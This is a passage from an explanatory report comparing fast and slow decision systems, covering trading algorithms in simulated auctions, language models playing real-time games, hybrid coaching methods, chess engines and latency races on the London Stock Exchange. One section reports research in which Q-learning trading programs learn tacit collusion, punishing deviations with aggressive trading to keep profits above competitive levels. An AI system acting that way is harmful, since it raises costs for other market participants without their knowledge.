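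With the measured times, AA takes about 1.4 times as long as SHVR, and SHVR earned significantly more. Most of the other pairings showed no significant difference, so only one pairing supports the finding that a simple, fast program beats AA. The TBSE experiments contradict that finding, since AA beat SHVR in them with both fixed and moving prices. Hanifan and Cartlidge compared average profits in 100 runs with equal numbers of each program, while Cliff and Rollins counted wins across 19 mixes. The disagreement could come from those choices or from the way each simulator represents delay.

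Being faster sometimes reduced profits. In another version of the experiment, each trader acted once per step and the faster ones tended to go first. SHVR earned more against GVWY when SHVR was slower, because GVWY's generous quotes were already in the order book when SHVR acted. SHVR did better against ZIP when it was faster.

Hanifan, Watson and colleagues (2021), in *Time Matters*, looked at urgency, meaning how a program behaves as a deadline approaches. ZIP tends to hold on to its profit margin and can end a session with no deal. A modified version called ZIPP has to post a more generous quote if it has waited too long. Each concession is

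δ = |L − q| / (T − t)

where L is the limit price, q the last quote, T the deadline and t the current time. A buyer with a limit of 120 who last bid 100 raises the bid by 1 with 20 seconds left, and by 4 with 5 seconds left.

ZIPP earned significantly more than ZIP and also beat GDX. It lost to AA in markets with only those two programs, but when AA, GDX and ZIPP shared a market, AA and ZIPP did not differ significantly. These tests used the frozen simulator, so the improvement came from better decisions about when to settle, not from faster computation.

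An even simpler rule about timing won a trading tournament at the Santa Fe Institute in 1990. The economist Todd Kaplan's program waited while others negotiated, then took the best offer when the bid and ask were close together or time was running out. If too many traders do this, few are left to negotiate and the market works badly. SHVR and GVWY similarly depend on other traders. SHVR needs a sensible price to undercut, and GVWY profits only when another trader has posted an offer worth taking.

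The timings in all these experiments depend on the code as well as the strategy. Hanifan and colleagues cite a measurement that puts GDX at about ten times AA's reaction time, but a better programmer or a faster chip could shrink that gap without changing any decisions. The algorithms date from 1993 to 2008, and trading firms may have better ones they keep secret. The markets are also very simple, with one asset, limit prices supplied by the experimenter, and no news to interpret, so knowledge of the wider world has no use. AA and GDX are as narrow as the programs that beat them, so their defeats are evidence about latency and decision quality, but not about generality.

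Researchers have also tried neural networks in BSE. *Deep Learning can Replicate Adaptive Traders in a Limit-Order-Book Financial Market* (2018) trained one only by having it observe ZIP, and the network earned more than ZIP. *Automated Creation of a High-Performing Algorithmic Trader via Deep Learning* (2020) used snapshots of the order book to train a network to imitate AA and ZIP. Neural networks usually need far more computation per decision than ZIP does, but BSE doesn't penalize them for the extra time. The 2018 network's advantage might disappear in a simulator where the market keeps moving while traders compute.

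### Learning programs that profit by holding back

A simple program can also earn a lot because its rivals are equally simple. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a different kind of market, in which a few speculators know an asset's true value and a market maker sets the price after seeing total orders. When the speculators trade heavily, they reveal what they know and move the price against themselves. They would earn the most as a group if they all traded less, but each has a reason to trade more than the others.

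The speculators were Q-learning programs, which keep a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. After every trade, the program updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

The forgetting rate α is the weight on the latest result, and ρ is the weight on future profits. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Occasionally it picks one at random, but it does this less often over time and eventually stops.

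These programs reached profits above the competitive level without communicating. When there was little random trading by others and prices tracked the asset's value only loosely, they learned to trade cautiously. If the price moved too far from its expected level, they all traded aggressively for a while, which cut everyone's profits and so worked something like a threat. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

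In noisier or more efficient markets, the same programs traded cautiously because of a learning error, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". Suppose a program correctly values an aggressive order at 10 and a cautious one at 8, ignoring future profits, and its forgetting rate α is 0.1. One unlucky loss of 20 lowers the aggressive estimate to 7. The program switches to cautious orders and, once the random trials have stopped, never tries the aggressive order again, so the estimate stays too low. A lucky result does less lasting damage, because the program keeps using the aggressive order and the estimate drifts back down. When every program makes this mistake, they all trade cautiously and earn more. Higher forgetting rates made the learning worse and raised profits further.

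Dou and colleagues then let the programs choose how sophisticated their learning would be. The programs could collectively settle on less advanced learning, even though any one of them could have earned more by upgrading alone. But one upgrade would push the others to upgrade too, until hardly any profit was left. The simple programs therefore did well only because they had no smarter rival, and in a real market an outside firm could introduce one. All the programs in the main experiments used the same algorithm with the same settings, which makes coordination easier.

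The columnist Aaron Brown argues in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025) that "collusion" is the wrong label because it means a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper itself says there was none. The profits are above the competitive level regardless of the label. Goldstein's ECB forum slides add that, in early theoretical work, people may still have an advantage over such programs in many cases.

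### Language models in the same auction

Language models are the first general systems among these traders. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, September 2026) repeated one of Smith's experiments with GPT-5.4, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each market had 11 buyers and 11 sellers, all running the same model, and an equilibrium of six trades at $2.00. The agents took turns, so a model could reason for as long as it needed. No language model traded against ZIP or GVWY. The table gives the results for the last of five rounds, averaged over ten runs for each model.

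| Traders | Trades | Spread of prices around equilibrium | Share of possible profit earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | 11.7% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | 28.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | 15.6% | 67% |
| People (Smith, 1962) | 6 | 3.5% | not reported |

None of the models matched Smith's students, even though supply and demand were symmetric. Random ZIC quotes had been enough for human-like results under that condition. The smallest model came closest, but Struski and colleagues caution that they did not design the experiment to test the effect of model size, and three models are too few to show a trend.

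The main problem was that agents were reluctant to close a deal. They usually improved on the best price by a single cent, and GPT-5.4 mostly waited until the spread had almost vanished. This is almost the opposite of GVWY, which takes any profitable offer at once and never tries to improve the price. Many rounds reached their limit of 300 turns with profitable trades still available. A higher limit might have allowed more of these trades, though the market would still have been slow to reach equilibrium. In its written reasoning, Gemini used more words such as "maximize" and "increment" while it was holding out, and more such as "secure" and "guarantee" when it crossed the spread.

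## What happens when language models must act while the world keeps moving?

The language models in Struski and colleagues' auction took turns, so they missed no trades by reasoning for a long time, but they might have missed many in a market that kept moving. A language model writes its output one token (a short piece of text) at a time, so longer reasoning takes more time, and larger models usually need more time for each token. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 put language models in simulations that kept running while the models decided what to do.

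### Different tasks, different best speeds

Kang and colleagues applied their formula for a moving world to share trading and the video game Street Fighter. They used Qwen2.5 models with between 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and varied how precisely the computer handled those numbers. Using 8 bits per number instead of 16 can double a model's speed with almost no loss of quality. Using 4 bits can make it four times as fast but often ruins its answers. Mixing 8-bit and 4-bit layers in one model let them choose speeds in between.

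The trading test replayed second-by-second prices of Nvidia and Amazon shares from August 5, 2024, a day when stock markets around the world fell steeply. Each model started with $10,000 and made a decision only when the gap between buying and selling prices was wide enough. All the models saw the same information, but those that answered sooner got better prices.

A 14-billion-parameter (14B) model with a fifth of its layers in 4-bit form did best. It answered in 713 milliseconds and earned 26.52% in the day's trading, while a 7B model answered in 386 milliseconds and lost 7.25%. The slowest version of the 14B model took 1,302 milliseconds and still earned 17.20%. Answering sooner can mean more losing trades when a model makes poor decisions. The 7B model often missed profitable patterns, and making it faster did not help: it lost 3.28% at 619 milliseconds and 12.94% at 394.

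Speed did help the model that made good decisions. Switching the 14B model from 16 bits to 8 raised its return from 17.20% to 23.14%. The switch should barely change the model's answers, so most of the gain probably came from answering half a second sooner. Further compression made its decisions worse, and its return fell to 12.93% when it answered in 623 milliseconds and to zero at 558.

Kang and colleagues had language models play Street Fighter against each other, with 40 matches between each pair, and rated them by Elo, a scoring system borrowed from chess. A model with 3 billion parameters (3B) that answered in 195 milliseconds came first at 5.99, ahead of a 7B model that took 354 milliseconds and scored 2.33. The fastest model, a 1.5B model that answered in 142 milliseconds, came last of the six in the published ranking, at −1.25. Each move in the game takes about 200 milliseconds to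 play out, so the 1.5B model had given up quality for extra speed that it couldn't use.

These results are weak evidence about real trading. They come from two stocks, one day and one family of models. A 26.52% daily return would double a trader's money in three days, which is unrealistic, so the returns are useful only for ranking the models. Kang and colleagues also assumed the benefit of speed, because they decided how much worse a late order's price would be. They reported only the best mix of 4-bit and 8-bit layers for each model, which may make the mixed versions look better than they are.

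### The same games, paused and running

Switching models changes speed and judgment together. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates them by having each model play the same games twice, once with the game paused during every decision and once with it running. Its benchmark, RealtimeBench, has six types of game. Models read a text description of the situation and pick from a list of legal actions. When the game is running, a model's last action continues while it decides, so Mario may keep running toward an enemy. Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure progress toward a fixed target, such as 85 pieces of food in Snake.

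The main comparison was between GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and Jev, a commercial model built for quick decisions. Jev takes a situation and a list of options and returns a probability for each option in a single pass through its network, without writing any text.

Jev is fast and can handle a wide range of tasks. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on 87 kinds of question, from spotting phishing emails to forecasting. Jev got 72.6% right with a median latency of 321 milliseconds. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 5.5, got 81.1% right but cost about 70 times as much as a fast language model. The contest between Jev and GPT-6.1-sol therefore mainly tests latency and decision quality, and we can learn little from it about generality.

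| Game | GPT-6.1-sol, paused | GPT-6.1-sol, running | Jev, paused | Jev, running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario (running and jumping) | 48.2 | 6.2 | 29.3 | 21.8 |
| Snake | 42.7 | 0.1 | 39.7 | 15.0 |
| Tetris | 57.1 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 17.7 |
| Temple (dodging obstacles) | 43.9 | 0.6 | 25.7 | 10.9 |
| River (steering and shooting) | 38.0 | 0.1 | 41.6 | 8.6 |
| Bird (flying through gaps) | 33.2 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
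| Average | 43.9 | 1.5 | 28.3 | 13.5 |

GPT-6.1-sol won five of the six games when they were paused and lost all six when they were running. It averaged about 19 seconds per response, compared with about half a second for Jev. In Snake, its median response took 14 seconds, long enough for the snake to move 21 squares, and the model collected about one piece of food every ten games.

Jev also lost about half its paused score when the clock was running, so half a second was still slow for these games. When Pan and colleagues doubled the clock speed, Jev's average fell to 6.6. GPT-6.1-sol's average hardly changed because it was already very low.

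Among the models that answered within a second, judgment mattered more than speed. StartLux 27B had the highest average score of the 13 models in the running games, 16.62, although it took 0.82 seconds per response and was slower than Jev. The fastest model, JevK5 4B, answered in a quarter of a second and scored 7.42. Open-Jev-2B took 0.41 seconds and scored 1.65, barely more than GPT-6.1-sol, which took 19 seconds. No model averaged above 16.62 until Pan and colleagues had a slower model coach the fast ones between games.

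Pan and colleagues ran GPT-6.1-sol only at its medium reasoning setting, so it might have done better in the running games if it had reasoned less. Language models designed for speed did a little better. MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed averaged 1.6 seconds per response and scored 5.95, still less than half of Jev's score.

### Where quick and careful agents fail

RealtimeBench compares several clock speeds but does not vary difficulty separately. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) varies time pressure and difficulty independently in three games. In Freeway the agent crosses a busy road, in Snake it collects food that soon disappears, and in Overcooked it prepares soup with a scripted partner.

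The experiments measured time in tokens so that results would not depend on the computer. Each step of the game lasted as long as the agent needed to generate a set number of tokens. If no action was ready, the agent kept moving in the same direction or, in Overcooked, stood still.

The reactive agent used the language model DeepSeek V3 and gave a short answer at every step. The planning agent used DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length, and could spend several steps working out a sequence of moves. The table shows their average scores across the three games at medium difficulty, where 1 is the best possible score. The times in minutes are based on the speed Wen and colleagues measured on DeepSeek's own service.

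| Tokens per step | Approximate time per step | Reactive agent | Planning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 25 minutes | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| 16,000 | 13 minutes | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| 8,000 | 6 minutes | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| 4,000 | 3 minutes | 0.39 | 0.05 |

When the time per step was halved, the planner went from scoring twice as much as the reactive agent to scoring less than a third as much. The break-even point differed between games. In Snake, the planner had already fallen behind at 16,000 tokens. With a later model, DeepSeek V3.2, the two agents scored almost the same on hard versions of the games at 16,000 tokens, but the planner was far behind at 8,000.

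The reactive agent struggled with harder games instead. At 8,000 tokens per step, its average score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones. Harder problems make careful thought more valuable only if there is enough time to finish thinking, and the planner still scored lower, falling from 0.31 to 0.04.

One game of Snake shows how each agent fails. The reactive agent went for the nearest food and was trapped three steps later. The planner correctly worked out that this food led to a trap and that it had time to wait for safer food. But the snake kept moving while the planner worked, and a plan made for its old position steered it into a wall.

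Wen and colleagues tried cutting the planner's reasoning short, but R1 scored only 0.01 when it was made to act after 4,000 tokens. Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter could be interrupted safely because it always kept its best answer so far, but half-finished reasoning often contains no usable move. Wen and colleagues' remedy, AgileThinker, runs a quick model and a slow one side by side.

The "high" time pressure here is mild by human standards, since three minutes is a very long time to choose one move in Snake. The planner failed mainly because R1 wrote so much before it acted. That could come from how the model learned to reason, and different training might prevent it.

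### Training under the clock

Schneider, Schneider and colleagues tested that possibility in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026). Most reasoning models learn on problems that don't change while the model thinks, such as mathematics and coding, so their training doesn't teach them that delay can be harmful. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on Snake and on Frogger, a game about crossing traffic. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model plays many games and training strengthens the behaviour that earned the most reward.

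The method had three parts. First, the game kept running during training, so an agent that thought for too long could be hit by a car. Second, the software inserted each new state of the game into the agent's reasoning as soon as it appeared, so the agent could change its mind partway through. Third, the clock started slow, at 1,600 tokens per step, and gradually sped up over the course of training.

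For comparison, they trained the same model in three other ways. One version output actions without reasoning, another learned in games that paused until it moved, and a third had a fixed limit on its reasoning before each move. In each game, every model then played three tasks it had trained on and one it had not.

The agent with the full training matched or beat the non-reasoning agent at every speed tested, including 50 tokens per step. Fifty tokens take a little over two seconds at the speed Wen and colleagues measured, and the shortest interval in their experiments was 80 times as long. On the familiar tasks, the fully trained agent earned on average 33% more reward than the non-reasoning agent, and the version with a fixed limit on reasoning earned 15% more.

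In Snake, Schneider and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time. At 50 tokens per step on the familiar tasks, the model trained on games that wait for its move earned a reward of 0.02 out of a possible 1. Training with a running clock raised this to 0.55, adding updates during reasoning raised it to 0.60, and adding the gradual speed-up raised it to 0.85. On the unfamiliar task, the updates and the speed-up together raised the reward only from 0.52 to 0.60.

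Training did not remove the trade-off between speed and quality. On the unfamiliar Frogger task, where the frog has to cross the road and come back, the fully trained agent won 94.6% of games at 400 tokens per step but only 69.3% at 50. At the faster speed, 19% of its games ended because it acted too late and 11.7% because it chose a bad move. At that same speed, the reasoning agent trained in games that waited for its move lost every time by acting too late, while the one with the fixed limit always acted in time but made a fatal move in 75.8% of games.

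Training moved the break-even point to much shorter intervals. The agent learned when further thought was worth the delay, which is the choice that the value of computation describes. If the clock left time only to name an action, even this agent would have to act without reasoning.

Reasoning also helped with unfamiliar tasks. The non-reasoning agent earned 28% less reward on them than on familiar ones, while the reasoning agents each earned at most 10% less. This is some evidence that reasoning helps agents generalize, but the new tasks were variations on the familiar games, and all the results come from a single 4B model.

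### Short games, fixed menus and faster chips

These games last minutes and reward progress along the way, which suits a model that makes one reasonable choice at a time. Longer tasks may not suit such a model. Chen and colleagues found that Jev and an ordinary 9B language model were both 67.8% accurate on single steps taken from longer tasks. When models had to complete long tasks from start to finish, the best language model succeeded 32.9% of the time, while four small models of Jev's type succeeded at most 3.1% of the time.

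The games also supply most or all of the options. RealtimeBench's version of Tetris lists possible placements for each piece along with measurements of the board, and Bird offers eight preset flapping schedules. A model gains nothing by thinking of an unlisted action, so these games, like trading, are a weak test of what generality is worth.

Conventional game-playing programs can also make better decisions than slower language models, even without time pressure. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared nine language models with such programs in arcade games that paused for each move. In Boulderdash, where falling rocks can trap the player, a program that searches through possible moves won 56% of its games and no language model won any. In Escape, a navigation game, the best language model had a higher win rate than the same program, 96% to 68%.

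Latency depends on hardware. Kang and colleagues' mixed versions relied on 4-bit arithmetic, which only Nvidia's Blackwell chips supported. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) tested voice assistants that reason while the user is still talking. A 1.7B model finished reasoning in time on 88% of mathematics problems and a 4B model on 52%, but on slow processors the reasoning almost never finished in time.

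Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of computer could matter in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*. They trained a small network to imitate a scripted player in a shooting game, then delayed the script by as long as the network took to respond. The drop in the script's performance showed the effect of lateness, and any further shortfall by the network came from worse decisions. On a Windows computer, lateness lowered the hit rate by 6.5 to 8.7 percentage points, and worse decisions lowered it by a similar amount. On a Linux computer, lateness caused no loss, but worse decisions still lowered the hit rate by 5.6 points.

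Faster hardware can therefore change which system wins, even if neither makes better choices. *StreamDecisionBench* (2026) points out that a system that always chooses correctly but takes L seconds to respond is wrong for about L seconds after every change in the right answer. If the answer changes once a minute, such a system with a 19-second delay is right about 68% of the time. It would lose to a system that responds in half a second and chooses correctly in 85% of cases. If both became ten times as fast, the slower system would be right about 97% of the time and would win.

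That calculation assumes the world changes at the same pace as before. Traffic does not speed up when chips improve, so slower reasoning should become useful in more driving decisions over time. Traders do not get this benefit from faster chips if their rivals buy them too.

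## Can a slow system win by building or guiding a fast one?

The 2018 discussion of trading raised the idea of a hybrid system, in which a fast component acts and a slower, more capable one designs, trains or guides it. The slow component doesn't have to make each decision in time. If hybrids work, fast versus slow is partly a false choice. But the slow component has to put its knowledge into a form the fast one can use before that knowledge goes out of date.

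### Coaching between games

Pan and colleagues found that GPT-6.1-sol usually beat Jev in paused games and lost to it in running ones. They then tried using GPT-6.1-sol, the slower model, to coach Jev. Their method, Two-Timescale Offline Recursive Self-Improvement (TORSI), leaves both models' networks unchanged and improves only the written instructions that Jev receives while it plays. Each of the six games has its own set of instructions.

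Each round has four steps. First, Jev plays ten tasks in real time while the software records each situation, each choice and how late the action took effect. Second, GPT-6.1-sol looks for the causes of failure and tests corrections. The recordings can't show where a different move would have led, so it reloads saved moments from those games and tries alternatives with the game paused or slowed down. Jev also tries draft instructions at full speed, because advice that works in a paused game may be useless to a player who acts half a second late. Third, GPT-6.1-sol writes new instructions based on what worked and failed in these trials. Fourth, Jev plays ten different tasks with the new instructions, which replace the old ones only if Jev's average score rises.

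The coaching produces short rules. One Mario rule is to release the jump button before jumping again, and one Snake rule is to keep an escape route open instead of chasing food into a dead end. GPT-6.1-sol takes no part in the scored games, so its 19-second responses don't hurt performance there. The table gives Jev's scores on ten tasks per game that the coaching never used.

| Game | Before coaching | Round 1 instructions | Round 2 instructions |
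|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 21.8 | 25.0 | 23.1 |
| Snake | 15.0 | 19.4 | 26.6 |
| Tetris | 17.7 | 18.8 | 27.8 |
| Temple | 10.9 | 24.9 | 23.1 |
| River | 8.6 | 13.7 | 24.9 |
| Bird | 7.1 | 14.3 | 16.0 |
| Average | 13.5 | 19.4 | 23.6 |

The second-round instructions for Mario and Temple failed the check in the final step, so Jev kept the first-round ones for those two games. With the instructions it kept, Jev's average rose from 13.51 to 24.19, well above any uncoached model's. Its teacher, GPT-6.1-sol, had averaged 43.9 in paused games, so coaching closed only about a third of the gap between Jev's real-time average and its teacher's paused one.

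Most of the first round's gain depended on both the teacher and the student practicing. When the teacher wrote instructions from the recorded failures alone, Jev averaged 13.08, slightly worse than with no coaching. The average was 14.14 when only the teacher practiced, 13.07 when only the student did, and 19.35 when both did. The versions did not all get the same amount of practice, which may account for some of the difference. Three other methods of revising a model's instructions, with the same teacher and student, reached 13.22, 14.52 and 16.59 at about the same cost.

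The final check can also let bad advice through, since it uses only ten tasks per game. In the version without practice, new instructions for Temple raised Jev's score on those tasks from 3.65 to 4.48 but lowered it on the test from 10.86 to 4.17.

Pan and colleagues gave Jev's instructions, unchanged, to three other models. StartLux 4B's average score doubled from 12.22 to 25.05, but about four fifths of that gain came from Temple, where its score jumped from 2 to 65. StartLux 27B's average rose from 16.62 to 20.43, but it got worse at two games, including Tetris, where its score fell from 33 to 24. MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed, which is slower, improved only from 5.95 to 7.30. All three played the same six games, so the results don't show whether the instructions would help in a new game.

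The method also needs an environment that the teacher can rewind. A trading firm can replay yesterday's prices, but the replay won't show how other traders would have reacted to a different order. Pan and colleagues warn that a fast actor can repeat a teacher's mistake many times before a person steps in, and that sharing the instructions among models would spread the mistake further.

### Planning during the game

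A slow model can also help while the game is running. Wen and colleagues built AgileThinker from the two DeepSeek models they had tested separately, the quick V3 and the slower R1. R1 plans without interruption, for several game steps if necessary. Near the end of each step, V3 chooses a move based on the current state and whatever R1 has written so far.

Even when R1 hasn't finished choosing a move, its reasoning often contains something V3 can use, such as a warning that the nearest food leads into a trap. V3 has the snake's current position, so it can follow the warning without relying on an outdated position.

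At medium difficulty, AgileThinker averaged 0.90 with 32,000 tokens per step, about the same as R1 alone. With 4,000 tokens, it averaged 0.58, well above R1 or V3 alone. When Wen and colleagues kept the limit at 8,000 tokens and made the games harder, AgileThinker fell from 0.88 to 0.50, about half of V3's drop. They repeated the comparison with a real-time limit of six minutes per step, and AgileThinker again scored highest in all three games. It led V3 by 0.88 to 0.24 in Freeway but only 0.45 to 0.37 in Snake.

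The combination is most useful when the time per step is neither very long nor very short. In Snake at medium difficulty, R1 alone beat the combination with 32,000 tokens per step (0.96 to 0.83), and V3 alone beat it with 4,000 (0.48 to 0.42). With the later DeepSeek V3.2 on hard games at 4,000 tokens, the quick agent beat the combination in Freeway and Overcooked. A quick model can spoil a good plan when there is ample time, and reading half a plan may distract it when there is very little.

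Running two models at once takes more computing power, which might make the comparison unfair, so Wen and colleagues had the two models take turns within the same total number of tokens. AgileThinker's score dropped from 0.84 to 0.72 in Freeway and from 0.92 to 0.85 in Overcooked, and rose slightly in Snake. It still beat either model alone in all three games, so most of the advantage comes from dividing the work.

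V3's best share of the 8,000 tokens per step was about 5,000 in Freeway and about 2,000 in the other two games. With only 500, V3 could not use R1's advice. If it had more than it needed, it finished early and missed reasoning that R1 produced in the meantime.

Wen and colleagues also had R1 write a program to play in its place. This worked in Freeway, where a program can search through the possible ways across the road. With 8,000 tokens per step, R1's programs scored 0.70 in Freeway, compared with 0.23 when R1 planned the moves itself. On the hardest version, the programs scored slightly higher than AgileThinker, 0.53 to 0.51.

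The programs did badly in the other games. In Snake, they looked only a few moves ahead and scored 0.18, below V3's 0.48. In Overcooked, one program left the cook standing still with an onion because every pot was full, when it could have put the onion down and served a finished soup. R1 also wrote programs whose priorities conflicted at different times, so the cook switched back and forth between jobs. A slow system can hand a task over completely to a program only if a compact rule covers the task, and R1 could not find one for these two games.

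### Chess engines since 2017

Computer chess shows what happens over a longer period. A chess engine searches through possible lines of play and evaluates the positions they lead to. Both players have the same time on the clock, so an engine with a slow evaluation examines fewer positions before each move rather than moving later.

In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess engines. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). AlphaZero evaluated positions with a large neural network trained entirely by playing against itself, which took far more computation per position than the formula experts had written for Stockfish. AlphaZero won despite examining almost 900 times fewer positions because it judged them better.

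The same design also learned Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first demonstration that a game program could be both general and strong. The method was general, but AlphaZero trained a separate network for each game.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that followed AlphaZero's approach, beat Stockfish by 106 points to 94 in a 2020 final, as *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship* reports. The 26 decisive games imply 19 wins for Leela and seven for Stockfish. But Stockfish won that summer's other big final, in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), by 23 wins to 16 with 61 draws. The two approaches were therefore close in strength before Stockfish had any neural network.

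In August 2020, Stockfish's developers adopted an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE) small enough to run on an ordinary processor. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that a chess move changes only one or two pieces, so the engine recalculates only the affected parts of the network. The developers had trained the network on millions of positions that an engine had evaluated by searching ahead. The slow work happened during training, and the finished network could approximate the search's result almost at once.

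The network still took longer than the old formula. Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* reports that the new version examined over 50 million positions a second, about half the previous speed. But in 60,000 quick test games against the old evaluation, it scored 63% of the available points, a gain of 93 Elo points. Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* puts the whole release about 130 points above its predecessor. Stockfish gave up some speed to evaluate positions better, though far less than AlphaZero did.

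Leela then helped train Stockfish. For Stockfish 14, Leela's developers supplied billions of positions that Leela had evaluated, and the Stockfish team combined them with billions of its own. By Stockfish 19, the latest major release, the training set had grown to hundreds of billions of positions, and the team used a strong Leela network to rescore them all. The team measured Stockfish 19 as up to 44 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 18. Leela, the slow evaluator, does its work in advance, much as GPT-6.1-sol does for Jev.

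Stockfish now usually beats Leela, the engine it learned from. It won the 2025 TCEC final against Leela with 36 wins, 21 losses and 43 draws. In the 2026 final it beat a newer engine, Reckless, by 59 points to 41 for its twelfth title in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Leela can still finish ahead, as it did by one point in a shorter event, according to Chessdom's *Leela Chess Zero wins TCEC Swiss 7*. Stockfish probably wins most matches because it combines some of Leela's ability to evaluate positions with a much larger search, which can exceed 500 million positions a second on the best hardware.

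Better design has also reduced the time Stockfish needs to analyse a game. The Stockfish team says that version 17 analyses games at least six times as fast as version 14 at roughly the same quality. Users of version 14 could get that speedup from a free download rather than by buying a faster computer.

### When a designer is worth paying

In a hybrid, the fast system makes each decision and the slow system redesigns the fast one. The slow system can take longer than a single decision allows, but it must finish each redesign early enough for the new design to be useful for a while before the environment changes again. Its value therefore depends on how often the environment changes.

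Suppose a trading rule earns $100 a day while it suits the market and $40 a day once the market has changed. After each change, a designer can produce a new rule in five days for $500. The table compares a 360-day year of hiring the designer with one of keeping the original rule. The numbers are invented and leave out the value of the original design.

| Market changes every | Redesigns in the year | Profit added by the designer |
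|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | $0 |
| 180 days | 1 | $10,000 |
| 60 days | 5 | $14,000 |
| 30 days | 11 | $11,000 |
| 20 days | 17 | $6,800 |
| 10 days | 35 | −$7,000 |

As the market changes more often, the designer becomes more valuable, because the original rule would be out of date for more of the year. Beyond a certain point the value falls, because each new rule has little time to earn back its cost. A designer who took one day and charged $50 would still add about $17,000 in a market that changed every ten days. So the slow system's speed and price matter again in fast-changing markets, though it has a day to respond while the trading program has microseconds.

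If the environment never changes, the owner needs the designer only once. A program that crosses the road well in Freeway will keep working as long as the traffic follows the same rules, so R1 doesn't have to revise it. The same is true of many industrial controls and of the calculations inside accounting software. General intelligence may have been needed to invent them, but the firms that use them have little reason to keep paying for it.

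Chess complicates this, because its engines keep improving even though its rules are fixed. The Stockfish team says version 18 is stronger than any human even on old or cheap hardware, so a person who only wants an unbeatable opponent could stop upgrading. But an engine that competes in the TCEC has to keep improving because its rivals do. A competitor's environment includes its rivals, so it can change quickly even under fixed rules.

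A good design may also earn its designer very little compared with its value to users. TORSI's two rounds cost $24.39 in fees for all six games, or about $4 a game. GPT-6.1-sol costs about 51 cents per task when it plays the games itself, and Jev costs about one cent. By using Jev instead, a customer would recover the coaching fee after about eight tasks per game, provided that the longer instructions don't raise Jev's fee much. The seller of the slow model earns nothing more after the coaching until the game changes, and the customer can copy the instructions to any number of fast players at no extra charge.

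A narrow system can be the designer as long as the changes stay within its field. Leela only plays chess, yet it has been an excellent teacher for Stockfish, although people did the broader work of inventing the network and deciding what to train it on. Leela can rescore another hundred billion chess positions, but it could not write Jev's instructions for Tetris. GPT-6.1-sol, a general system, coached Jev in six different games without any retraining.

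## In real markets, do the fastest or the best-informed earn more?

The owner of a hybrid system still has to choose how much to spend on speed and how much on judgment. Share trading is a good place to compare the two, because firms compete on both and exchanges record orders to the microsecond. The evidence that speed makes money is fairly direct. Better information also makes money, but its effect is much harder to separate from everything else a trading firm does.

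### A race on the London Stock Exchange

A race usually begins with a price change somewhere else. Suppose a market maker is offering 200 shares in London at £10.01. Market makers are firms that post offers to buy and sell and earn the spread between them. A related price then jumps in Chicago, and the London shares are now worth £10.02. The offer is stale, so the market maker sends a message to cancel it. At almost the same moment, several fast trading firms send orders to buy.

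The exchange processes messages for each stock one at a time. If a buy order arrives before the market maker's cancellation, its sender gains a penny a share, or £2 in total, at the market maker's expense. Otherwise, the market maker avoids the loss. Everyone else gets a notice that they were too late. Economists call profiting this way latency arbitrage, and traders call it sniping.

Researchers can use the failure notices to count races. Ordinary market data leave these notices out, so they show who traded but not who tried and failed. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used the exchange's complete message records for the 350 largest UK-listed companies, covering 43 trading days in 2015 and about 2.2 billion messages. They counted a race when at least two traders went for the same share at the same price, some succeeded and some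 failed, and the messages arrived too close together for the second to be a reaction to the first.

The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner's lead over the first loser was most often between 5 and 10 microseconds, and the median lead was 46 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the loser's message reached the exchange first, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers put the winner's ahead. GPT-6.1-sol's typical 19-second response in the video games is about 400,000 times the median lead.

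Races took up only 0.043 seconds of the day for an average FTSE 100 share but accounted for about 22% of trading volume. The average race was worth about £2, and the winner lost money in roughly a fifth of races if its position is valued one second later. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races were worth about £60 million a year in the UK and $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide.

The global figure is extrapolated from nine weeks of data at one exchange, using the relationship between race profits, trading volume and volatility. It also depends on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. Windows from 50 microseconds to 3 milliseconds give estimates between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion. Racing firms compete for these sums before they pay for microwave links, specialised hardware and engineers. The estimates leave out futures, bonds, currencies and options,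 where similar races occur.

The races cost other investors about 0.5 basis points (0.005%) of the value they trade, or 50p on a £10,000 trade. That is enough for a large fund to notice, though a household hardly would.

### Fast orders and informed orders

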